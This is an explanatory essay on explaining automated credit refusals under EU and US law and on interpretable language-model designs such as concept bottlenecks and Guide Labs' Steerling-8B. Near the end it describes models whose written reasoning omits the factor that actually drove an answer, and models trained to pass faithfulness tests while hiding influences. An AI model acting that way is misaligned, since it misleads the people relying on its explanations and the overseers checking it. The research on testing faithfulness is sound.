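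The judgment also makes it harder for a lender to conceal its use of an input such as race by giving a true counterfactual that doesn't mention it, because the applicant must be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A counterfactual therefore probably needs to come with a list of the inputs.

The Court also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. A country can't decide the outcome of every such conflict in advance. Instead, the company has to give the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation contains other people's data.

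An interpretable model helps here even if the applicant never sees it, because an official can quickly check the lender's letter against the formula.

### Specific reasons in the United States

American law entitles a refused credit applicant to reasons, but not to a general account of the lender's logic. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to state the specific, principal reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they missed the qualifying score isn't enough. In its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against someone. In the Bureau's example, a letter may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the period was too short.

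The commentary also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants and name the factors on which she falls furthest below it. For a linear score with independent features, these differences are the SHAP values. The refused loan applicant has −15 points for her open loans, where the average is −10, and an average 18 points for employment, so her letter would name the number of open loans.

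Another accepted method is to compare her with applicants who only just passed. Suppose they have 7 years of employment and 3 loans on average. She then scores 3 points below them on employment and the same on loans, so the letter would give length of employment as the reason instead. The choice of baseline can therefore change the reason she receives, even though the formula and her application are the same, and both letters would be lawful.

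If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act may also require the notice to include the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB applied the duty to machine learning. It told lenders they could not use a complex algorithm if doing so prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to check the approximation.

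The CFPB withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025. It was one of 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre that advises lawyers on how to keep using them in court. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency also withdrew a circular on the sample forms for refusal letters at the same time. The regulation is still in force. Under the copy that CustomsMobile last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, ticking the closest reason on a form is still not enough if it wasn't the factor the lender used. A lender using a black-box model must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons in late 2026, but has less official guidance on whether SHAP values can supply them.

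### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

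Unlike the GDPR rule, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer looked at a score but also used her own judgement. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR still covers most fully automated refusals.

It is unclear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main duties for systems such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, but it didn't amend or postpone Article 86. On a literal reading, the right is already in force. However, the postponed sections include the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't apply to them until then. Private lenders with older scoring systems may not have to comply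 even then, because the Omnibus exempts systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly.

A Bulgarian court sent the CJEU questions about Article 86 in November 2024. The answers may not help much with credit decisions, because the dispute is about a telecoms customer's unpaid bills (Inside Global Tech, *CJEU Receives Questions on the AI Act Relating to Automated Decision-Making*, 2025).

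For the refused loan applicant, the three rules could lead to quite different letters:

| Rule | What the letter might contain |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | We used your 6 years of employment and your 3 open loans. With one more year or one fewer loan, we would have approved you. |
| Regulation B | Number of open loans. |
| AI Act, Article 86, if a loan officer decided | Our system scored your employment and open loans, and your score was below our usual threshold. The officer refused the loan mainly for that reason. |

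American lenders are free to write more than this, but the applicant can't count on it.

### Does secrecy justify withholding the model?

Under EU law, information is a trade secret only if it is actually secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that prints its whole formula on every letter can't keep it secret. Rudin acknowledged that companies that charge for individual predictions could lose their profits to an interpretable model. That loss would be serious for a credit bureau that sells scores, but it matters less to a lender, which earns its money from loans and whose rivals may have quite different applicants.

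A post-hoc explanation reveals less in each letter, but it can still reveal a lot. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) showed that gradient-based explanations can let an outsider reconstruct a model from far fewer queries than its outputs alone would require. For the loan formula, the gradient consists of the two weights, so one such explanation reveals nearly everything. *Model Extraction from Counterfactual Explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) found that counterfactuals can also help an outsider build a close copy.

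These results concern outsiders who can obtain many explanations, whereas a loan applicant normally gets one. A lender can limit how many it gives each person, although applicants may pool their letters. Keeping the model secret is therefore a better reason to use a complicated model with post-hoc explanations than to use a short formula, but the protection is partial and depends on how many explanations the lender gives in total.

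A lender with a good reason to protect its formula can still tell each applicant which of her data it used, what values it had on file and which changes would have led to approval. It can give the formula to the authority instead. A lender without such a reason loses little by including the formula in its letter to the applicant, provided the formula is short enough to read.

### Does privacy?

A model is built from other people's records, and publishing it may reveal something about them. A model with two weights fitted to thousands of borrowers reveals practically nothing about any one of them, but a large decision tree can reveal more. Suppose each leaf shows the share of its past borrowers who repaid. In a leaf with 500 borrowers, changing one person's outcome moves that share by only 0.2 percentage points. If a leaf has only one borrower, anyone who recognises her from the tests on the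 path learns whether she repaid. The lender can avoid this by setting a minimum number of borrowers per leaf, though this will probably make the tree less accurate.

Post-hoc explanations can put privacy at risk. Shokri, Strobel and Zick found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021) that some gradient-based explanations leak information about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Being in the training data can itself be sensitive, for example if a debt collector trained the model only on people who had defaulted.

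Showing similar past cases is riskier still, because the explanation consists of other people's records. A lender using the tabular foundation model that predicts from its five nearest cases could show a refused applicant the actual basis for the last step of the prediction, but it probably could not send her five other people's credit files. It would have to remove enough detail that nobody could recognise the borrowers, and she might then be unable to see why their cases resembled hers. The list of scores that the Vienna expert wanted for CK raised the same difficulty. Under the CJEU's procedure, an authority or court would have to see such data first.

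### What if applicants adjust to the formula?

Lenders may also fear that applicants will change their behaviour just to score better. The refused applicant is two points short, and each open loan lowers her score by five. She could take out one new loan and use it to pay off two old ones. That would leave her with two loans instead of three and raise her score to 28, although she would owe as much as before.

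A post-hoc explanation doesn't prevent this. The counterfactual "with one fewer loan, you would have been approved" makes the trick more obvious than the formula does, and even the American letter mentions her loans. Publishing the formula does make it easier to plan before a first application. But a lender that has to give reasons can't hide which inputs matter, so keeping the weights secret only makes applicants' adjustments less precise.

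Rudin answered that if people can game a system, its designers probably designed it badly. If the inputs are causes of repayment, an applicant who improves her score also becomes more likely to repay, and the lender benefits from telling her how. The lender in the example could replace the number of loans with total monthly repayments. Merging two loans would then improve the applicant's score only if it lowered her monthly bill, which would probably make the debt easier to repay.

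This is a good argument for choosing better inputs, but besides being a cause, each input must have a weight that matches the size of its effect. Suppose each point on the score corresponds to one percentage point in the chance of repayment, and only two of the five points per loan reflect the burden of the loan itself, while the other three reflect that people with many loans tend to manage money badly. An applicant who scores 20 and closes a loan will reach 25 and get approved. Her chance of repaying has risen by only two percentage points, so she is as risky as someone who used to score 22.

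Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) proved in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a score to encourage real improvement requires solving a causal inference problem, so the lender can't find the right weights by fitting past data more closely. The lender could get some evidence by following up applicants who closed a loan after a refusal, although they may differ from those who didn't. It also has to verify what applicants tell it, since someone who lies about her years of employment gains the points without becoming a better borrower.

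Publishing is therefore safest when the lender can check the inputs and has tested what happens when people change them. Fraud detection is a much harder case because its inputs are usually signs of fraud, such as a mismatch between two addresses, and a fraudster who learns about a sign can remove it and continue the fraud. The AI Act also treats the two differently, excluding systems for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit scoring.

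## Can a large neural network serve as its own explanation?

A lender that uses a formula with two inputs can print the formula in a refusal letter. Suppose the lender instead has a language model read each application and answer "approve" or "refuse". A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and even a small one may have several billion weights. If the lender published all the weights, a refused applicant would have a perfectly faithful explanation, but reading 8 billion weights at one per second would take her about 250 years.

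Following the arithmetic wouldn't help her much either. The model performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or 16 billion in all. In Slack and colleagues' experiment, people did barely better than chance at predicting how a small change to the input would affect the output of a network with three hidden units.

The weights also mean very little on their own, unlike those in the loan formula. Suppose one unit in a network computes max(0, 2*x*) and the next layer multiplies the result by 3. A second network computes max(0, 6*x*) and multiplies the result by 1. The two networks give the same output for every *x*, although all their weights differ. To find out what the 2 does, a reader has to trace everything downstream of it.

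A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things, which *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls polysemanticity. For example, a unit that responds to mortgages, Portuguese verbs and closing brackets has no sensible one-line description.

Published weights are still useful, because outsiders can run the model, test it and look inside it. But any explanation they produce this way is post hoc. For the model to serve as its own explanation, developers have to change it so that people can read at least part of it. Gao and colleagues count a design as interpretable if its readable parts lie on the path to the output, so that changing them has a direct effect on what the model does.

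### Forcing a network through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that forces a network's prediction to pass through variables with human-readable names. The lender's network might read an application and produce a value between 0 and 1 for "steady job", "heavy debts" and "savings". A short formula would then turn those values into a score:

$$\text{application} \rightarrow \text{concept values} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

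The lender could print the values and the formula in its letter. To train the network, the lender needs past applications that someone has labelled with the right concepts, as well as a record of who repaid.

The known fault of this design is leakage: concept values carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose the formula multiplies the value for "steady job" by 40 points. The network assigns 0.9 to people with steady jobs in one district and 0.8 to people with equally steady jobs in another. Both values look like a yes, but people in the second district lose four points, so someone who would otherwise have passed by two points is refused. This can happen without anyone intending it. If the district helps to predict repayment but isn't one of the concepts, training rewards the network for encoding it in the value of another concept.

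The printed formula still accurately describes what the model does with the number. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes causal from semantic faithfulness. In its example, a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the concept's value, but the name only partly describes what the value contains.

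One remedy is to train the part that recognises concepts only on the concept labels, and to train the final formula on the true concept labels instead of the network's guesses. Training then no longer rewards hiding extra information in the concept scores, but the model also loses any useful information that the concept list omits. A hybrid bottleneck adds a side channel for that information. The lender's score would then be the sum of a part based on named concepts and a part from the unnamed side channel. The side channel usually restores some accuracy, but the more the score depends on it, the less of the score the named concepts explain.

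### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, which presented its 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, in August 2026. Steerling-8B is a hybrid bottleneck like the lender's, but far larger, with 33,732 named concepts and another 101,196 that it learned without names.

No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs had another language model tag 44 million short passages with words describing their subject, purpose and tone. Guide Labs then grouped the tags, had a model name the groups, and trained a further model to label the whole training corpus, about 11 billion passages. Experts would choose the inputs of a clinical score, but no experts chose these concepts. Steerling-8B learns a concept such as "gradient clipping" from the passages that another model labelled that way.

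Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models write strictly from left to right. For each position, it computes a list of numbers $h$, the hidden state. An ordinary model multiplies $h$ by a fixed list of weights $W_y$ to get a score for token $y$, and the tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

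$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the total for the named concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the total for the unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. Each named concept $i$ has a learned direction $K_i$ and a strength $k_i$ between 0 and 1, so $\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$. Because the last step only multiplies and adds, the score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}_y = W_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

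Named concept $i$ contributes $k_i \,(W_y \cdot K_i)$ to the score, where the dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. With the finished model's settings, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one score.

Suppose the model is choosing between "mortgage" and "garden", and the only active named concept is "personal finance", with a strength of 0.9. These numbers are invented:

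| Part of the score | "mortgage" | "garden" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Personal finance" | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 4.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Remainder | 0.9 | 3.2 | −2.3 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The differences between tokens' scores matter more than the scores themselves, because a concept that adds 3 to every token's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In this case, "personal finance" explains why "mortgage" gets the highest score, but the remainder shifts the prediction quite strongly towards "garden", and nobody can say why.

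### How much the named concepts explain

The three parts add up to $h$ exactly, but this guarantees little, because the remainder is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. The sum would be exact even if the concept directions were random. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model relied mostly on the remainder, the split would be correct but explain almost nothing. They therefore randomly suppress parts of the remainder during training, which pushes the model to rely on its concepts.

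To check the result, they measure the concepts' share of each score. If the named concepts contribute $N$ to the score, the unnamed ones $U$ and the remainder $R$, the share is

$$\frac{|N| + |U|}{|N| + |U| + |R|}$$

The average share was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after the company had trained it to follow instructions. Both figures include the unnamed concepts. In the invented example, the share for "mortgage" is 85%, but "personal finance" accounts for only 60 points of that. The measure also ignores contributions cancelling out. If the named concepts add 5, the unnamed ones subtract 5 and the remainder adds 1, the concepts' share is 91%, although the final score equals the remainder.

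Guide Labs could have raised the share to 100% by removing the remainder. It kept the remainder because removing it from a smaller model reduced capability too much.

A study of 100 concepts tested how well their names fit. Nine people looked at the words that were unusually common in passages with a given label, and found a recognisable idea in 55% of cases and nothing coherent in 17%. For 34 concepts, people then rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This is good evidence that the names describe the labelled passages. But the people rated words from the training text, so the study can't show that Steerling-8B's own concept values mean the same thing.

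For the trained model, a language model judged whether the tokens that each concept promotes most fit the concept's name. The average was 3.81 out of 5, which suggests a real but loose match. A second measure, the error in predicting which concepts a passage contains, is less informative than it looks. It was 0.002 at every stage of training, and zero would be perfect. However, the labelling model assigned only about eight concepts to each passage in a held-out sample, or a share $p$ of about 0.00025 of the whole list. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept that same probability would have an average error of

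$$-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) \approx 0.0023$$

An error of 0.002 is therefore compatible with the model recognising concepts only slightly better than a predictor that doesn't read the text.

The labels also apply to whole passages and not to single tokens. The model combines its values $k_t$ for the hidden tokens $t$ in a passage into one probability that the concept appears somewhere:

$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

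Two tokens at 0.5 combine to give 0.75, and one token near 1 is enough alone. The model can therefore satisfy a "tax law" label by activating the concept at a comma. Guide Labs partly addresses this by adding up contributions over a passage before showing them, but readers shouldn't rely much on exactly where a concept appears.

To limit leakage, the developers initially replaced all the model's concept values with the true labels during training. They later did this only half the time, and finally not at all, because no labels are available when someone uses the model. By the end, training could again reward the model for encoding extra information in its concepts. None of the company's four interpretability measures tests directly whether it does. The closest one checks only for linear relationships between the named and unnamed parts. This measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company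 trained the model to follow instructions.

Attempts to control the model through its concepts also show that a concept's name can be a poor guide to the model's behaviour. After the main training run, the developers added a concept's direction to the network's internal states and checked whether the text moved towards that concept. For about a third of the concepts, the model's concept value stayed near zero however strongly they added the direction. They then trained the model to respond to these additions. In a test on 72 concepts, the average presence of the target concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the average quality of the text rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Asking the earlier version for the concept in the prompt produced less of it (0.91) but much better text (1.59).

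### The network behind the concepts

Even if every concept were named perfectly, the explanation would cover only the last part of the computation. Guide Labs' concept module has about 4% of the model's parameters. Most of the rest belong to the network that computes the hidden state from the text, and the module computes the concept values from that hidden state. If the lender used Steerling-8B, the applicant might learn that the concept "financial instability" had contributed to her refusal, but she would still not know what in her application had activated it. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model.

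Steerling-8B's developers connect an output to the input text with Integrated Gradients, one of the post-hoc methods that did little better than guessing in most of Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments. Post-hoc methods often have to compare a word with an artificial stand-in for its absence that never appeared in the model's training. Steerling-8B has an advantage here because it was trained to predict text with hidden tokens, so the marker for a hidden token appeared constantly in its training. But Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model at blends of the marker and the actual word, which did not appear in training.

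The model can also display passages from its training data that resemble an output. Madsen and colleagues describe this as similarity, not cause. A passage may closely resemble the answer without having affected it.

### What Steerling-8B gives up

The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%, which makes Steerling-8B's score about 11% lower in relative terms, but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but scored well below OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The six models date from 2023 to early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how Steerling-8B compares with the strongest models of 2026.

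The gap was wider for the instruction-following version, the one a lender would probably use. That version averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five similar models, a relative gap of about 26%. Madsen and colleagues call both versions competitive for the amount of computation, but that description is fairer for the first version than for the instruction-following one.

These comparisons don't isolate the price of interpretability, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. The scaling experiments come closer. Guide Labs trained models of between 10 million and 5 billion parameters in two architectures, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in blocks, each with and without the concept module. For each of several computing budgets $C$, it found the model size with the lowest prediction error $L$ and fitted a curve of the form

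$$L = a\,C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative $\alpha$ means that the error falls faster as the budget grows. For the architecture that Steerling-8B uses, $\alpha$ was −0.053 without concepts and −0.072 with them, so the models with concepts seem to catch up as they grow. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curve partly to how badly the concept module handicaps the smallest models. The list of concepts is the same length for every model, so the module takes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest one.

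The experiments support the claim that the error added by the concept module doesn't grow with scale, within the range they cover. The four compute budgets for models with concepts run from $10^{19}$ to about $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations, a factor of 31, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of those budgets. A curve fitted to the small models predicted an error of 2.61 for it, and the actual error was 2.72. The model therefore typically gives the right token about 10% less probability than predicted, which is a good forecast for such a large extrapolation. But Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model without the concept module, so the added error at full size remains an estimate.

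All these results come from Guide Labs, which offers the model in a product, and language models did much of the judging. The company has released both versions along with the tools for attribution and steering, so outsiders can check its claims. It would be especially useful to test whether people who have seen the concept contributions for some outputs can predict what the model does with a changed text. In the French loan experiment, people often felt that an explanation had helped them when it hadn't.

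### Networks with fewer connections

In other designs too, a reader can understand the last step but not the earlier ones. Gao and colleagues describe the Backpack language model, in which every word has several fixed lists of numbers for its different senses, and the output is a weighted sum of these lists. A reader can examine the senses of "bank" one by one and see that the model relied on the financial one. But an ordinary neural network computes the weights, so the reader can't see how the model arrived at them.

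OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, from 2025, are designed to make the computation itself easier to understand. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models, and in a weight-sparse one most of the weights are zero. A zero weight is equivalent to a missing connection, so each unit depends on only a few others. This makes it easier to isolate a circuit, the small part of a network that carries out a particular task.

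Sparsity could help by reducing the number of paths a person has to follow. If every unit takes input from 1,000 units in the layer before, a billion paths lead to each unit from three layers back. If every unit takes input from only five, there are 125. A patient person could follow 125 paths, but would still have to work out what each unit responds to. A concept bottleneck names its units, but doesn't show how the network arrived at their values.

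Gao and colleagues warn that strong sparsity constraints can also make training harder and may leave a model less capable or less robust. A lender that limits its formula to two inputs faces a similar trade-off, but a language model has to handle far more varied material with its remaining connections.

### Letting past examples decide

A developer can also leave the network as it is and replace only its last step. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) train a neural network as usual, then use it only to turn each text into a list of numbers. A simple classifier makes the decision from those numbers. It might find the training texts whose numbers are most similar to the new text's and take the majority label, or it might sort texts into groups with a decision tree or a clustering method. The developer can then show people the training examples that determined the answer.

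A reader can normally understand a decision tree's decision from its questions, but here the questions would be of the form "is the 517th number above 0.3?". These numbers lack the intuitive meaning that Lipton requires of inputs, so Su and colleagues explain a decision by the training texts that end up in the same leaf.

They tested the method on detecting toxic comments and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. With three networks trained for these tasks, the simple classifiers differed significantly from the original networks in only 12% to 27% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, and some of those differences favoured the classifiers. The classifiers also did much better than four larger language models whose internal numbers they used, but this is less surprising because the classifiers had learned from labelled examples, while the language models had received no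 training on the tasks.

Suppose a website flags a comment because five of its nine nearest neighbours are toxic. Showing all nine explains the vote completely. If the website shows only the nearest three and two of them are harmless, the explanation contradicts the decision. Su and colleagues describe this as a choice between performance, faithfulness and simplicity. The website can use many examples and show them all, show only some of them, or use fewer and perhaps predict less well. Developers face the same choice with the tabular foundation model that predicts from past borrowers.

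People can also contest the examples. If the author of the flagged comment can show that one of the five toxic neighbours has the wrong label, the website can remove that neighbour. The tenth nearest comment then replaces it in the vote, and if that comment is harmless, the decision changes. Su and colleagues report that they found examples whose removal changes a decision more often and more accurately than an earlier method did.

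The explanation is faithful to the simple classifier but not to the original network, which may give a different answer. If a website keeps using the network, the classifier is only a surrogate. Even if the website switches to the classifier, the network still determines which texts count as similar, as in the tabular foundation model. The method works better for tasks with a fixed set of answers than for writing whole paragraphs. Developers can't use it if the training examples are private.

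### Explaining an ordinary network from outside

Most developers use language models that nobody designed to be readable. One way to look inside such a model is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's hidden states as sums of a few recurring features:

$$h = \sum_i a_i d_i + e$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of a feature, $a_i$ is its strength (zero for most features at any moment), and $e$ is the reconstruction error. People or other models then name a feature based on the texts that activate it. Researchers have found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge this way, and others related to emotions and safety.

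The equation looks much like Steerling-8B's. If someone fits a sparse autoencoder to the last hidden state and keeps the error term, each score can be split just as exactly. The difference is that Steerling-8B's developers fixed the concept names before training and pushed the model to use the concepts, while a sparse autoencoder describes a model that has already learned to work without it. Gao and colleagues consider the reconstruction error a basic limitation of the method, because the features only approximate what the model computed. If the error contains whatever made the model refuse a loan, a list of features will miss it.

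Madsen and colleagues also report two findings from a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points found different features, and autoencoders with random components did as well as fully trained ones on two standard kinds of test. The first finding resembles the unstable feature rankings of retrained models, except that here the model stays the same and only its explanation changes. The second may be due more to weak tests than to poor features, since a useful test should distinguish trained components from random ones. Guide Labs has an interest in presenting the rival approach as weak, but these are serious problems for anyone who wants to give a list of features as the reason for a decision.

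Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is the easiest explanation to read, and the lender could forward it as written: "The applicant has three open loans and only six years of employment, so I recommend refusal." The written steps can affect the answer because they become part of the model's input as it continues. But ordinary training does not require them to give the actual reasons for the answer. The applicant's name may have determined the refusal, and the model may then have produced a plausible argument for it.

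Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that someone thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. Madsen and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 onwards as evidence that written reasoning can be unfaithful, including *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Written reasoning may still help people predict a model's answers to related questions, which is the test proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. But explanations that are usually right do little to protect the refused applicant if hers leaves out the effect of her name.

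### Making faithfulness easier to test

Andreas Madsen, one of Steerling-8B's developers, had argued two years earlier that neither designing readable models nor explaining unreadable ones had ensured faithful explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) objects that developers of readable neural networks usually constrain only one part of the network and leave the rest a black box.

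Their main example is attention in older models. Attention gives each position in a text a weight, and people took these weights to show which words mattered. But in these models another network had already mixed information from different words before the weights were applied, so a large weight on "loan" might reflect the word "unpaid" next to it. Another example is a network that answers questions by combining modules with names such as "find" and "filter". A reader can follow the sequence of modules, but each module is itself a neural network and, much as with leakage, there is little guarantee that it does what its name suggests.

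They object to post-hoc methods because the people who explain a model have no control over how it works. The 2024 paper acknowledges that such methods can be useful when someone checks the result independently, as when an explanation suggests a hypothesis about a drug and chemists test it. It also gives two practical reasons why companies keep using them: few have the expertise to build their own readable networks, and simple readable models can't compete with language models on text.

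Madsen and colleagues recommend looking for new approaches and describe three that were emerging. Developers could design models so that the faithfulness of an explanation is easy to measure, train models so that their explanations become more faithful, or build models that produce an explanation with each prediction.

Training a model with hidden words, as in Steerling-8B, is one way to make explanations of its answers easier to test. Suppose an explanation claims that the phrase "three open loans" was the main reason for a refusal. One can hide the phrase and see whether the answer changes. An ordinary model's answer might change only because text with a gap is unlike its training data. Retraining the model without the phrase, as in the ROAR benchmark, would test a different model. A model trained with hidden words can be tested without retraining, and the test shows whether the phrase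 mattered, but not why.

Training a model to give more faithful explanations is riskier, because it will learn to satisfy whatever test the developers use. If the test hides only one phrase at a time, the model might learn to name phrases that pass but omit two others that affect the answer only in combination. A model that writes its own explanation can have the same fault, and fluent prose makes it harder to notice. Madsen and colleagues warn that researchers took faithfulness for granted in both of the older approaches and could easily do so again. The lender would therefore need to test the explanations on its own applications before sending any out, and again whenever it retrains the model.
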